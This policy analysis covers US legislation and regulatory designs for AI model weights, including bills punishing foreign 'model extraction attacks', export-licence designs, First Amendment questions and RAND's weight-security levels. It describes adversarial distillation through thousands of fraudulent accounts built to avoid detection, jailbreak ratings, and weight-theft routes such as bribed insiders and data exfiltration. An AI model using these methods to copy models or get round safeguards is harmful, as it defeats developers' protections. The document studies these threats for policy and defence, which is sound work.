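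Faisal also reports that the package would address Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, in language backed by McCormick. Part of what McCormick sought in S. 3519 could therefore become law even though the bill never left Scott's committee. Congressional leaders had not yet released the final text, so it was unclear how much of S. 3519's definition remained. The provision as described covers the use of chips and would not give Commerce authority over a foreign customer's use of an American model.

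None of the measures reported for the package would require a licence to export model weights. Any pending bill that Congress does not enact, alone or as part of another law, will lapse when the 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Lawler and McCormick would then have to reintroduce their bills, and the House would have to vote again on H.R. 2683, which it passed with 369 votes.

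## Bills to punish the copying of American models

The ENFORCE Act and the Remote Access Security Act focus on licensing exports and access. Two bills from 2026, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) and the Senate's BLADE Act, would instead punish foreign companies that copy the capabilities of American models without permission. The government would name these companies, and could then cut them off from American exports and freeze their American assets.

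### The evidence of copying

Both bills mainly target distillation, or training a "student" model on another model's answers. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The dispute is over foreign developers that distill somebody else's model, against its terms of service and often through false accounts. The student may also acquire dangerous capabilities without the original's safeguards.

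In February 2026 Anthropic disclosed that about 24,000 false accounts had exchanged 16 million messages with Claude, according to *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网. Anthropic later accused Alibaba of a larger campaign that used 25,000 fraudulent accounts for 28.8 million interactions in six weeks. In April the White House issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, blaming entities "principally based in China" for industrial-scale distillation.

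The most prominent accusation came on July 22, when Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, wrote that the Beijing company Moonshot AI had distilled Claude Fable 5 to develop its open-weight model Kimi K3. He said Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched access methods to avoid detection. *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (Johnson, 2026) notes that Kratsios did not explain how the government knew. Because of the June shutdown, Fable 5 had been on public sale for less than four weeks in total by then. That is long enough to improve a model late in its training, but K3 probably got most of its abilities elsewhere, possibly from older American models.

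Most of the public evidence comes from the companies that say they are victims, and they compete with the companies they accuse. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) provides more independent evidence, citing a person familiar with the matter who said that Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, was behind schedule on its next flagship model partly because American safeguards against distillation had improved. If so, at least one leading Chinese developer was relying on distillation. But Zhipu released a smaller model that month and credited its performance to a new design, so distillation is not its only source of progress.

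### What counts as an offence

Both bills call the offence a "model extraction attack". The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) defines it as extracting a closed model's capabilities without authorisation in order to replicate, develop, train or improve another AI model. The extraction must also do at least one of the following:

- get around access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions
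- use fraudulent or unauthorised credentials
- break terms of service that specifically forbid training other models on the outputs.

The U.S. Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026), the BLADE Act, has nearly the same definition. Under either bill, officials could infer the purpose from the activity's volume and timing, its concentration on particular abilities, coordinated use of several accounts, or a match with another model's development schedule.

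Both bills focus mainly on China and Russia, and the government could add other countries in Country Group D:5. They also cover any foreign person who carries out an extraction attack, so they could apply to a French company but would not apply to an American company that distilled a competitor's model.

Both bills also cover foreign middlemen who knowingly supply accounts to companies that the developer's location rules exclude. The bills exempt services that merely disguise a user's location to help people in excluded countries access the internet for free expression.

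### The list and the penalties

The bills differ most in how much discretion they leave the government. The House column describes the bill as introduced, before the House Foreign Affairs Committee amended and approved it.

| | H.R. 8283 | BLADE Act (S. 5252) |
|---|---|---|
| Who identifies offenders | State Department within 180 days; Commerce makes later assessments | Commerce, through the head of BIS, within 180 days |
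| Public list of attackers | State Department | Commerce |
| Entity List | A committee of agencies votes on whether to add offenders | BIS must add offenders |
| Blocking sanctions | The president may impose them | The president must impose them |
| Waiver | None | President may waive either penalty in the national interest |
| Status in early December 2026 | Approved in committee, 43 to 0 | Referred to the Senate Banking Committee |

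BIS can already put foreign companies on the Entity List. In November 2026, for example, it added the Singapore company Megaspeed and six others over the risk that they would divert chips. According to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), exporters now need a licence to send them anything subject to the EAR, and BIS will review licence applications with a presumption of denial.

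Listing an offender on those terms would restore a small part of the 2025 weight control. BIS deleted ECCN 4E091, but unpublished American weights are still generally subject to the EAR, so a developer would need a licence to send its weights to the listed company, whatever the model's size. The listing would probably not stop the company from using a model online, because BIS has long held that remote access to software is not an export.

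Blocking sanctions are broader. They freeze any property the offender has in the United States or that is held by an American, and prohibit transactions in it. Both bills rely on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act for these sanctions, with exceptions for humanitarian aid and for American intelligence and law enforcement.

H.R. 8283 would require BIS and the other agencies to hold their Entity List vote within 210 days of enactment, but the text published by the U.S. Congress appears to limit that vote to attacks after the first assessment, which is due on day 180. If so, the required vote would cover about a month of new attacks and none of the campaigns that prompted the bill. Officials could still respond to those campaigns with sanctions or BIS's existing powers. The BLADE Act avoids this gap by requiring BIS to list offenders from the first assessment too.

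The senators' press release, *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act* (2026), says the bill would "authorize" penalties, but the bill's text says the president and BIS "shall" impose them. To waive either penalty for a particular offender, the president must first certify to Congress that the waiver is in the national interest and explain why.

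*From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, a Just Security article by a supporter of the House bill, makes a good case for leaving penalties optional. If the president can withhold sanctions, a Chinese developer has a reason to stop copying and offer commitments that the United States can verify. The BLADE Act's waiver preserves some of that bargaining power, but a president who wanted to spare a company during trade talks would have to defend the decision to Congress, whereas under H.R. 8283 the president could spare the company by taking no action.

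Bill Huizenga, the Michigan Republican who also spoke for the Remote Access Security Act, introduced H.R. 8283 in April with John Moolenaar. The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) records a unanimous committee vote but no vote by the full House. Bill Hagerty, a Tennessee Republican, introduced the BLADE Act on August 5 with two Democrats and Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the committee that has the bill. Neither bill was among the measures reported for the defence package that Scott endorsed on December 3, and both will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress enacts them.

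### Whether the bills cover stolen weights

Both bills open with a statement of purpose that lists model weights among the things foreign companies might acquire without permission. That statement creates no offence, however, and the bills' definitions fit distillation better than they fit theft of a weights file.

H.R. 8283 uses the phrase "such querying" to describe all three kinds of misconduct, which suggests that the offender must have queried the model. A hacker who copied the weights from a server would not have done so. In the BLADE Act, the senators replaced "querying" with "extraction", so a hacker who got past technical controls and used the stolen weights to build a new model would probably commit an offence.

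It is less clear whether the bills cover a thief who simply runs the stolen model, because both definitions require an intention to replicate, develop or improve "another" model. A lawyer for the thief could argue that an exact copy is the same model. If Congress wants these penalties to cover all theft of weights, it should say so in the definition. Neither bill sets security standards that would make the theft harder.

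### Identifying the offenders

Copying is hard to spot. Anthropic's figures for Alibaba average about 1,150 interactions per account over six weeks, or 27 a day, and a programmer could easily use Claude that much. Anthropic would have to notice that thousands of accounts were sending related questions, sharing payment details or acting in coordination, and then connect them to a company that had tried to hide its involvement.

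Ordinary customers can produce usage patterns similar to those of someone copying a model. A foreign bank choosing between models might send each of them thousands of nearly identical questions from several accounts, and a safety researcher might ask mostly about one dangerous ability. Neither is training a competing model, but officials would have to infer this from the same kind of usage data.

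The BLADE Act has no minimum scale, despite "large-scale" in its full name. If a French university trained a small medical model on 5,000 of Claude's answers in violation of Anthropic's terms, it would, on a literal reading, have committed an extraction attack. Commerce would be unlikely to pursue the university, but if officials identified it as an offender, BIS would have to add it to the Entity List unless the president intervened.

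Critics of H.R. 8283 object that terms of service are a poor basis for federal sanctions because they are private contracts that vary between companies and change often (何, 2026, *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*). They want the bill to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction, and to explicitly protect open-source development and safety research. They also want a public summary of the evidence against each company on the list.

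Making fraud a requirement for sanctions would exclude most of the doubtful cases and still cover the campaigns Anthropic has described. A foreign company using its real name could then distil a model in open breach of contract without risking sanctions, but that seems acceptable because the developer could close the account or sue.

Supporters can reply that both bills already exclude training that the owner permits, and that an official investigation would be better than press releases. Just Security argues that regular reports to Congress would apply one method to every case and show how much each Chinese developer depends on distillation, which the public record does not yet do. But both bills forbid officials to publish a developer's confidential information on the list without the developer's consent. An accused company might therefore see little of the evidence, much of which would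 come from a competitor.

The difficulty of proof also explains why supporters prefer sanctions to lawsuits. Prosecutors can rarely reach people in China under American computer crime law, and a trade secrets case requires evidence linking particular outputs to a rival model's abilities. BIS has no comparable burden of proof, and it listed Megaspeed because of a "significant risk" of diversion without saying that any had occurred.

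### Whether sanctions would deter anyone

Zhipu's progress is awkward for supporters of the bills. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reports that Zhipu was already on the Entity List when it released an open-weight model that an American developer judged comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview at building complete cyber exploits. The committee still recommends penalizing companies that extract capabilities illicitly. A listing evidently does not stop a capable Chinese developer from making progress, although Zhipu might have progressed faster without one.

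Other developers have more to lose. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that, as of mid-October, BIS had not listed any Chinese open-weight company over distillation. These companies also still have some access to American technology. People familiar with Moonshot's plans told The Business Times that the gap between its major releases could double to a year or more if it lost access to overseas computing power. Blocking sanctions could also disrupt its payments and hosting. Alibaba, which has large businesses outside China, would be more exposed than a company that sells mainly at home.

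Supporters also point out that distillation weakens the chip controls. FDD Action (2026) argues that Chinese companies use it to avoid training models of their own. That claim is somewhat too simple, because training a student model still takes chips, but a developer that copies skills can save much of the cost of discovering how to produce them. Just Security adds that American companies cannot deter the copiers through their own defences alone, because the copiers gain a great deal and currently lose very little.

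The timing is a more serious weakness. The Alibaba campaign lasted six weeks, while the bills allow officials almost six months for their first assessment. Penalties could discourage later campaigns, but the offender would keep whatever it had learned, and if it had published its weights, other developers could build on them too.

Sanctions would also affect American businesses. The House committee found that companies across the American economy already use Chinese open-weight models, and that some new model licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements with the developer, which blocking sanctions would generally prohibit. Just Security accepts that cloud companies would face heavier screening duties, and recommends general licences and transition periods to limit the disruption.

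Technical defences are better supported by evidence so far, because they are already in use and may have delayed Zhipu. In October Anthropic stopped users from altering the history of a conversation, which makes it harder to extract Claude's reasoning. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a proposal for the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write guidance on such defences. Developers could also warn each other about suspicious accounts more freely if antitrust officials confirmed that this was lawful, as Just Security recommends. Neither the guidance nor the warnings would depend on proving who was behind a campaign.

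### What licences and penalties each leave open

A licence requirement for weights would not have prevented any of the campaigns Anthropic described, because the accounts received only the models' answers, not their weights. A licence for weights stored abroad could help slightly if BIS made the operator check its customers' identities, but it would not apply to a developer serving the same model from Virginia.

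The two bills have the opposite limitation, because they punish only what the developer has not permitted. If an American developer sold its weights to a Chinese company, the sale would not be an extraction attack, however dangerous the model. The buyer could use the weights to train a new model if the contract allowed it. BIS could review the sale only if a separate rule required a licence, for example because the buyer was on the Entity List.

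Both bills protect only closed models. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, a foreign company can copy the model or train another on its answers without committing an offence under either bill.

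## Designs for weight controls without country tiers

Sanctions for copying do not stop an American developer from giving its weights to a foreign company, and since November 2026 no general licence requirement has stopped it either. BIS could again require licences for exporting powerful closed weights without keeping a list of favoured allies.

Experts have published parts of such a rule since May 2025, many of them in response to the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models. More of this work covers when officials may restrict a model than who may hold a copy of the weights.

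### Where a control could act

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Export law fairly naturally covers what a developer might do with the weights before publication, such as sending a copy to another company, moving one to its own data centre abroad, or giving a foreign engineer access. But the EAR do not apply to published technology, so they do not cover the decision to post the weights online.

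That exemption gives developers a reason to publish their weights. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, pointed out that under the 2025 rule, a foreign developer that had trained a model on American-controlled chips could escape the control on its weights by publishing them (CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*). Any successor that licensed only private transfers would have the same gap, so a developer might need permission to send a dangerous model to one company in Dubai but could publish it without permission.

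Maldonado (2026), in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, would apply any evaluation requirement for open-weight models before publication, because nobody can recall the models afterwards. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness instead of tiers of countries, with release decisions depending on "demonstrated safety and contextual risk". An evaluation requirement before publication would protect against misuse by Americans as much as by foreigners, so it is closer to a domestic release rule than to an export control.

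The most specific suggestion for closed weights is a single sentence in Mayer Brown's note on the Anthropic order. Once BIS has identified the technical parameters that make models worrying, it could publish a control in ECCN 0Y521, so that every developer would know which thresholds concerned the government. The Y is a placeholder for a letter, and weights would presumably go under 0E521, since E is the letter for technology. BIS uses this holding category for items it wants to control before it has settled on a permanent entry. In January 2020, for example, it added software that trains neural networks to analyse satellite images, and required a licence for every destination except Canada. An entry lapses after a year unless BIS extends it or moves the item elsewhere on the control list.

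This would be quick, and BIS could try it without a new statute. But meeting Mayer Brown's condition would take most of the work, because BIS would first have to decide what to measure and who could receive the weights without a licence.

Two other proposals help with those decisions, although neither is specifically about weights. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) wants Congress to create an agency that reviews the security of frontier models. Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, examines how ordinary export controls apply to AI models and how governments could strengthen them.

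| Proposal | What would trigger action | Who would face limits | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayer Brown | Technical thresholds that BIS identifies across models | Not specified | Published entry in a temporary category |
| Rasser | Validated findings from a security review | Developers of frontier models | 30-day review before release; 72-hour emergency review |
| Maldonado | Defined capability thresholds, if the capability is not available elsewhere | Developers of hosted models | Written notice, time to fix the problem, deadlines and appeal |
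| SIPRI | Sensitive end uses, or particular AI technologies on a control list | High-risk destinations and end users | Published guidance from each government |

### Training compute, tested capability or a named model

A new rule could reuse the 2025 rule's threshold of 10^26 training operations. Developers know how much compute they use and can plan around the threshold, but training compute is only loosely related to how dangerous a model is.

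Testing what a model can do comes closer to the actual concern. The executive order of June 2, 2026 already contains a voluntary version of this approach. Reddy writes in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the order told the national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities and to design a framework through which developers could ask whether an unreleased model qualified. BIS could base a licence requirement on a model's result on that benchmark.

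A developer can't check its model against a secret test, but if the test is published, the developer could tune the model to fall just short of the threshold. Test results also go out of date. A model that fails to break into a network in March may succeed in June with better tools and the same weights. Maldonado suggests a public system for rating jailbreaks, the prompting methods that get around a model's safeguards, modelled on the one that security researchers use for software flaws. That would give "severe risk" a consistent meaning, but someone who holds the weights can remove the safeguards, so for a weight control, officials would have to rate what the model can do without them.

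Commerce could also name specific models, as it did in June. This is quick, but other developers learn nothing about how their own models would be treated, and a new version falls outside the order until Commerce acts again.

Whatever triggers a control, BIS gains little by restricting something foreigners can download. Maldonado wants officials to show that a capability is not already available in open-weight or foreign systems before they restrict an American closed model that has it. This test would be more precise than the 2025 exemption, which relied on general benchmarks, because a closed model can be unremarkable overall and still be ahead at hacking.

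This test would also limit how long a control lasted. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites an estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities in July 2026. If that gap holds, a licence requirement for a new hacking ability would be useful for roughly half a year. An 0Y521 entry that ran for its full twelve months would be out of date for much of that time, and a four-month licence review could take up most of the period in which the control was useful.

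The most practical design looks like a combination in which training compute could determine which models officials must test, and the test results could determine which weights need a licence. Most developers would then not have to deal with BIS, but the government would need enough people to do the testing. Rasser estimates that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, has roughly 30 staff and has received about $30 million in total funding since 2024. It has still completed more than 40 evaluations, so it may be able to handle a control that covers only a handful of models a year.

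### Location, headquarters or end use

Dropping the tiers mostly means reversing the default. BIS would let foreign companies receive weights unless they belonged to a barred group, rather than presume denial for every company outside a list of allies. BIS would still need a list of countries for the barred group, and Country Group D:5 plus Macau is the obvious choice, but BIS would not have to rank the remaining countries.

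A bar based on location is easy to apply, since the developer knows where the servers are. But a Chinese company could easily avoid it by opening an office in Singapore and receiving the weights there.

A headquarters test closes that gap, and BIS already uses one for advanced chips. But that test alone would let an American company store weights at its own site in Shanghai, so a rule needs to check both headquarters and location. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that the 2025 exception for weights combined the two. These tests can still miss some Chinese ownership. A company with a large Chinese minority investor has no Chinese parent, and a determined buyer can set up a company whose real owner is hard to identify.

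Controls based on end use have the advantage of not judging companies by nationality. Export controls already cover unlisted software and technology intended for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or for military use in countries under a United Nations arms embargo. Brockmann suggests that governments could extend the military controls to certain high-risk destinations and users, and state more clearly which uses require a licence, such as building AI into fully autonomous weapons.

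This approach suits a specialised model, such as one trained to identify tanks in drone footage. It works less well for general-purpose weights, because the same weights can answer customers' questions and search for software flaws. Brockmann also notes that authorities can see transfers of software and technology much less easily than shipments of goods, so enforcement depends on investigations such as specialised audits with digital forensics. A developer can ask a foreign buyer how it intends to use the weights, but can't easily check the answer after delivery. End use is therefore more useful as an additional reason to refuse a transfer than as the main test.

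A serious argument against barring only a short list of countries is that a Chinese buyer that cannot get the weights from California might get them from a friendly company in a third country. Copying a file is much easier than reselling a shipment of chips. When Commerce announced that it would repeal the AI Diffusion Rule, Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised the rule for keeping chips and weights from adversaries' trading partners as well as from the adversaries themselves (MacKenzie, in *Commerce to Repeal AI Export Controls, Hints at Replacement*). A rule without country tiers could forbid recipients to pass the weights on, but officials would have trouble detecting a breach, so they would have to rely on choosing trustworthy recipients at the start.

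### Allies and a company's own foreign sites

Equal treatment would remove the main diplomatic complaint about the 2025 rule. CSIS warned that middle-tier countries would gradually drift away from American control, perhaps without rebelling openly, for example by building a modest AI industry of their own. Poland and Israel would have less reason to drift away under a rule that treated them like France.

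If allies get no better treatment than anyone else, however, the United States can no longer use access to its weights to reward them for adopting matching controls. Rasser proposes another incentive, in which governments would first recognise each other's security evaluations, then agree on common tests, and align their export controls only in the long run. Rasser would start with an international network on AI measurement that has ten member governments, and add India, Israel, the Netherlands and Taiwan. For weights, officials could extend the idea to security inspections, so that the US government would accept an Indian inspector's approval of a data centre. Treatment would then depend on what a government does, which seems fairer than favouring a fixed list of allies, but the system would take years to set up.

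Transfers to a developer's own foreign sites are a simpler case. If Anthropic moved weights from Virginia to its own servers in Ireland, no other company would receive them, and Anthropic would have strong commercial reasons to protect them. Requiring a licence for each such move would slow down ordinary business and give BIS little information. But thieves could still steal the weights from the developer's own servers, so a sensible compromise would be to require notice and minimum security instead of a licence.

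The same conditions could cover sites that a foreign company runs. The Institute for Progress' *America's AI Exports Program* recommends offering foreign customers data centres in their own country together with confidential computing, a hardware technique that protects data while a computer is processing it. The think tank wants to reassure customers about their own data, but the technique can also hide a developer's weights from the company that operates the servers, so a foreign customer could run the model locally without getting a usable copy. A weight control could treat that arrangement more leniently than an ordinary transfer. No protection of this kind is perfect, and a hostile government with physical possession of the hardware would have plenty of time to attack it.

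### Foreign employees

A control on weights also affects people in the United States, because showing the weights to a foreign engineer in California would probably be a deemed export. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the export would be treated as going to the engineer's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.

Rozenshtein objects that such a restriction would make it hard to recruit foreign talent in the long run. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that more than two-thirds of the top-tier AI researchers working in the United States trained abroad, and that at leading labs up to 70 percent of technical staff were born abroad. Those figures overstate how many people would need a licence, because citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign persons. But even if only a fifth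 of a lab's engineers needed licences, the lab would have to reorganise much of its work.

The argument for some restriction is that an employee with access can steal the weights without breaking in, and a foreign government can put pressure on an employee's family back home. But nationality is a poor way to identify such employees, because a foreign government can also bribe an American. Limiting who can copy the weights would address the danger more directly, and most engineers can do their work through internal tools that never give them the file.

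A rule without country tiers could extend the 2025 exemption for permanent employees of top-tier companies to permanent employees of every company outside the barred group, if the company vets its staff and records every attempt to copy the weights. This would disrupt developers much less than the June order did.

### Rules, deadlines and courts

Critics objected to the June order's procedure as much as its substance. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, described the administration's wider approach as an emerging system of "de facto licensing" that operated in near-total secrecy and without explicit authority from Congress. Publishing a rule would address part of this criticism, but hostile buyers would also learn from it what to avoid.

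Rasser gives the most detailed timetable. Ordinarily, an agency would have 30 days to review a model before release, with outside validation and written findings. For an acute threat, it could do a 72-hour emergency review and issue a temporary order, but it would have to produce a full written determination within 30 days. The government would bear the burden of proof, orders would lapse if officials missed a deadline, and courts could review the result. The remedy for a narrow jailbreak might be a patch and monitoring, while a high-risk model whose safeguards people could bypass might face temporary limits on access.

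Most of these remedies suit a model on the developer's own servers. A developer can't patch or monitor a copy that another company runs independently, so a weight control has to operate almost entirely before the transfer. The 30-day review fits that requirement well. The 72-hour emergency order would help only if officials learned of a planned transfer in time, which is a reason to require developers to give notice.

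Automatic expiry also carries a greater risk for weights than for hosted models. Officials who miss the deadline on a hosted model can still issue a new order later, but if they miss it on a weight transfer, the recipient will already have the file. BIS could reduce that risk by limiting the control to a few models and allowing itself one extension, with written reasons.

Court review would probably require an act of Congress. ECRA exempts actions under it from the judicial review provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act, and Legion LegalTech would have had to overcome that exemption in its suit over Fable 5. Companies can still bring constitutional claims or argue that BIS has exceeded its powers. A robust regime for tracking and licensing the creation and spread of frontier models would also almost certainly require legislation, according to Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024)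 in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*.

The main constitutional claim would be that weights are speech. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that they are not, because weights function primarily as instructions for machines, whereas people use source code to express ideas to each other. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) likewise concludes that the First Amendment likely protects model algorithms but not weights. One Lawfare essay adds that a government may restrict the transmission of weights because of what they do, and that courts have repeatedly upheld such restrictions even on source code. Another Lawfare essay disagrees, arguing that language models have a clear claim to count as pure speech because they model expressive activity, and that courts should apply strict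 scrutiny, the most demanding test for a law.

In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing regime should include First Amendment protections regardless. The classic protections come from *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case about film censorship. Under that ruling, a censor must decide quickly, bear the burden of proof, and leave the final decision to a court that also rules quickly.

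In 1999 a federal appeals panel held in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* that licensing the export of encryption source code was unconstitutional, partly because officials had too much discretion and applicants could not get a court to review a refusal. The decision is not binding, because the court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case and the government relaxed its rules before the court ruled again. But a weight control with clear criteria, short deadlines and court review would be much easier to defend against the same arguments.

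These safeguards have drawbacks, because officials may not want to reveal classified evidence about a foreign buyer in court, and judges have little experience of evaluating AI models. The constitutional risk is greatest when a developer wants to publish its weights for anyone to study, and much smaller when it sells a confidential copy to one company. BIS could avoid most of this risk by limiting a new rule to private transfers, but that would leave publication unregulated.

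### An illustrative rule and three transfers

The following rule is an illustration that combines several of these choices:

1. **Trigger.** The rule covers unpublished weights if training took more than 10^26 operations, an official test finds a listed dangerous ability, and no downloadable model has the same ability.
2. **Barred recipients.** BIS applies a presumption of denial to recipients located in Macau or a D:5 country, to those whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there, and to companies on the Entity List.
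3. **Everyone else.** The developer gives BIS 30 days' notice of a transfer. It needs no licence if the site meets a published security standard, the recipient promises not to pass the weights on, and BIS does not object in writing.
4. **Employees.** Staff of companies outside the barred group may work with the weights whatever their nationality, provided that the employer vets them and controls copying.
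5. **Review.** The developer or the recipient can challenge an objection or refusal in court, under a new provision from Congress.

Suppose official tests find that an American developer's closed model can break into well-defended company networks without human help, and that no downloadable model can. Three parties want access to the weights: a cloud company headquartered in India, the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company, and one of the developer's engineers in California, a Chinese citizen on a temporary visa.

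| Recipient | Rule of January 2025 | Law since November 2026 | Illustrative rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian cloud company | Presumption of denial | Generally no licence | Notice, and no licence unless BIS objects |
| Singapore subsidiary | Presumption of denial | Generally no licence, unless it is a prohibited user or has a prohibited use | Presumption of denial |
| Engineer in California | No licence for a permanent employee | Generally no licence | No licence, if the employer controls copying |

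The Indian company benefits most from the end of the tiers. The developer tells BIS which data centre will hold the weights, who can administer the machines and how the operator will stop large files from leaving. If BIS finds that a Chinese-owned contractor maintains the servers, it can object until the operator replaces the contractor. If BIS finds nothing wrong within 30 days, the transfer goes ahead. A month may be too short to find a well-hidden problem, and BIS can't recall the weights once they have been transferred. If the Indian company later wants to send the weights to a partner in Brazil, the developer and the company have to go back to BIS.

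The **Singapore subsidiary** would pass a test based only on location. It fails here because its parent is headquartered in China, even if it wants the model only for customer service. The result would be less clear if a Chinese company owned 40 percent of an otherwise Singaporean firm. That firm might have no Chinese parent, so the developer would only have to give notice, and BIS would have to decide whether the Chinese investor had enough influence to obtain the weights. In either case, the rule would not stop the firm from using the model over the internet if the developer was willing to serve it.

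The exemption allows the engineer to work on the model through the company's systems. Without it, letting the engineer open the weights file would count as an export to China and face a presumption of denial. The exemption would not apply if the engineer put a copy on a laptop and flew to Shanghai, because that would be an actual export. An engineer who became a lawful permanent resident would no longer count as a foreign person and would not need the exemption.

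The rule would also stop applying to all three once a downloadable model had the same ability. That could happen before the Indian company finished installing its servers, according to the British institute's estimate.

### Whether controls can stop frontier AI from spreading

Graylin and Rosenwasser think the whole approach is mistaken. They accept that a powerful hacking model could give a hostile actor a real advantage and that the idea of controlling it "deserves a fair hearing". But three years of chip controls did not produce a lasting American lead. They argue that the gap with China narrowed instead, and that the controls may have sped this up by pushing Chinese companies to build cheaper models and give them away.

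Graylin and Rosenwasser also argue that restrictions drive away customers. On OpenRouter, a service that directs users' requests to different models, Chinese open-weight models accounted for less than 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 and about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026. National AI projects in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates build on Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight family. The day after Commerce restricted Fable 5, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised that anyone could use it without worrying about borders. They would rather keep American models open to the world and regulate them at home.

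Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. OpenRouter is only one part of the market, and its figures measure usage, not capability. Z.ai can't have trained GLM-5.2 overnight in response to the order, though it may have changed the timing or the advertising. The narrowing gap also doesn't show how far Chinese developers would have got with unlimited American chips. Feith (2026), a witness at a Senate Banking Committee hearing the day before the order, drew the opposite lesson from smuggling and loopholes in the chip controls and called for stronger rules and tighter enforcement.

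Graylin and Rosenwasser object mainly to cutting off a service on which hundreds of millions of people depend. The best reply is that a narrow weight control, unlike the June order, would not cut off any of those people, because it would restrict only copies of the weights. A bank in Frankfurt could keep using the model through the developer's servers, and under a tierless rule a cloud company in Frankfurt could normally host it too. Chinese companies would lose the most, and American developers have few reasons to share their best weights with them anyway.

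The reply is also weaker if developers rarely want to send their best weights to Chinese companies, because a licence requirement would then mostly prevent transfers that were already unlikely. It would mainly help in less obvious cases, such as a poorly secured data centre in a friendly country or a buyer with a hidden Chinese owner. It would do little about theft or distillation, and nothing about models that Chinese companies develop themselves. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, adds that controls on software and data have historically been far less effective than controls on physical goods.

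Supporters therefore have to defend the control as a way to gain time. Sceptics of export controls often accept that they can do this. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, concludes that chip controls can delay China's progress but cannot secure lasting American leadership, and a Just Security essay likewise argues that controls may gain time but can no longer determine who leads in AI. A delay of four to seven months would do little to keep the United States ahead of China permanently, but it could be valuable if it let hospitals, banks and software companies use the new model to find and repair their own weaknesses before attackers had a copy that nobody could switch off.

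## Domestic rules on securing weights and reviewing models before release

Two kinds of domestic rule apply to developers without requiring an export licence. Security rules require developers to protect model weights, and release review lets officials examine a model before its public release. Both apply regardless of who the customer is, so neither needs a list of countries.

### RAND's five security levels

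Most discussion of weight security uses a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues from the research institute RAND. The report sorts attackers into five classes by skill, staff, time and money, and defines a security level (SL) for each. A developer at SL3 can probably stop the third class of attacker and the two less capable classes.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Largest operation in that class |
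|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

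RAND's report found 38 distinct ways of attacking model weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive helped write the report. They include bribing an employee and exploiting a software flaw that only the attacker knows about. Even excellent encryption is of little use if dozens of engineers can copy the decrypted file to a laptop. RAND therefore recommended keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access to them, and limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold them.

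The speed limit on outgoing data works because weights are large. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. If the machines holding it can send out only 127 kilobytes a second, a thief needs six months to extract the whole file. The same connection can still carry about 30,000 words or word fragments a second, so the machines can keep answering customers. A busy service needs many such groups of machines, and the operator has to prevent a thief from taking a different piece of the file from each.

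SL5 is still a goal, and the 2026 *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is the first revision of a proposed standard for data centres that could plausibly withstand attacks by states whose expertise is years ahead of anything public. An essay published by the Institute for Progress (IFP) calls for a national effort to reach SL5 and warns that AI models will make attackers with few resources more dangerous. If so, a developer that leaves its defences unchanged will fall to a lower security level, because a criminal group with a good model may soon be able to carry out attacks that used to require a state agency.

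It is hard to know which security levels the leading developers meet. In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker said that companies do not state their level publicly and that some weights are still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops. Google DeepMind recommended RAND levels for particular dangerous capabilities in its 2025 safety framework, but this does not show that the company meets them.

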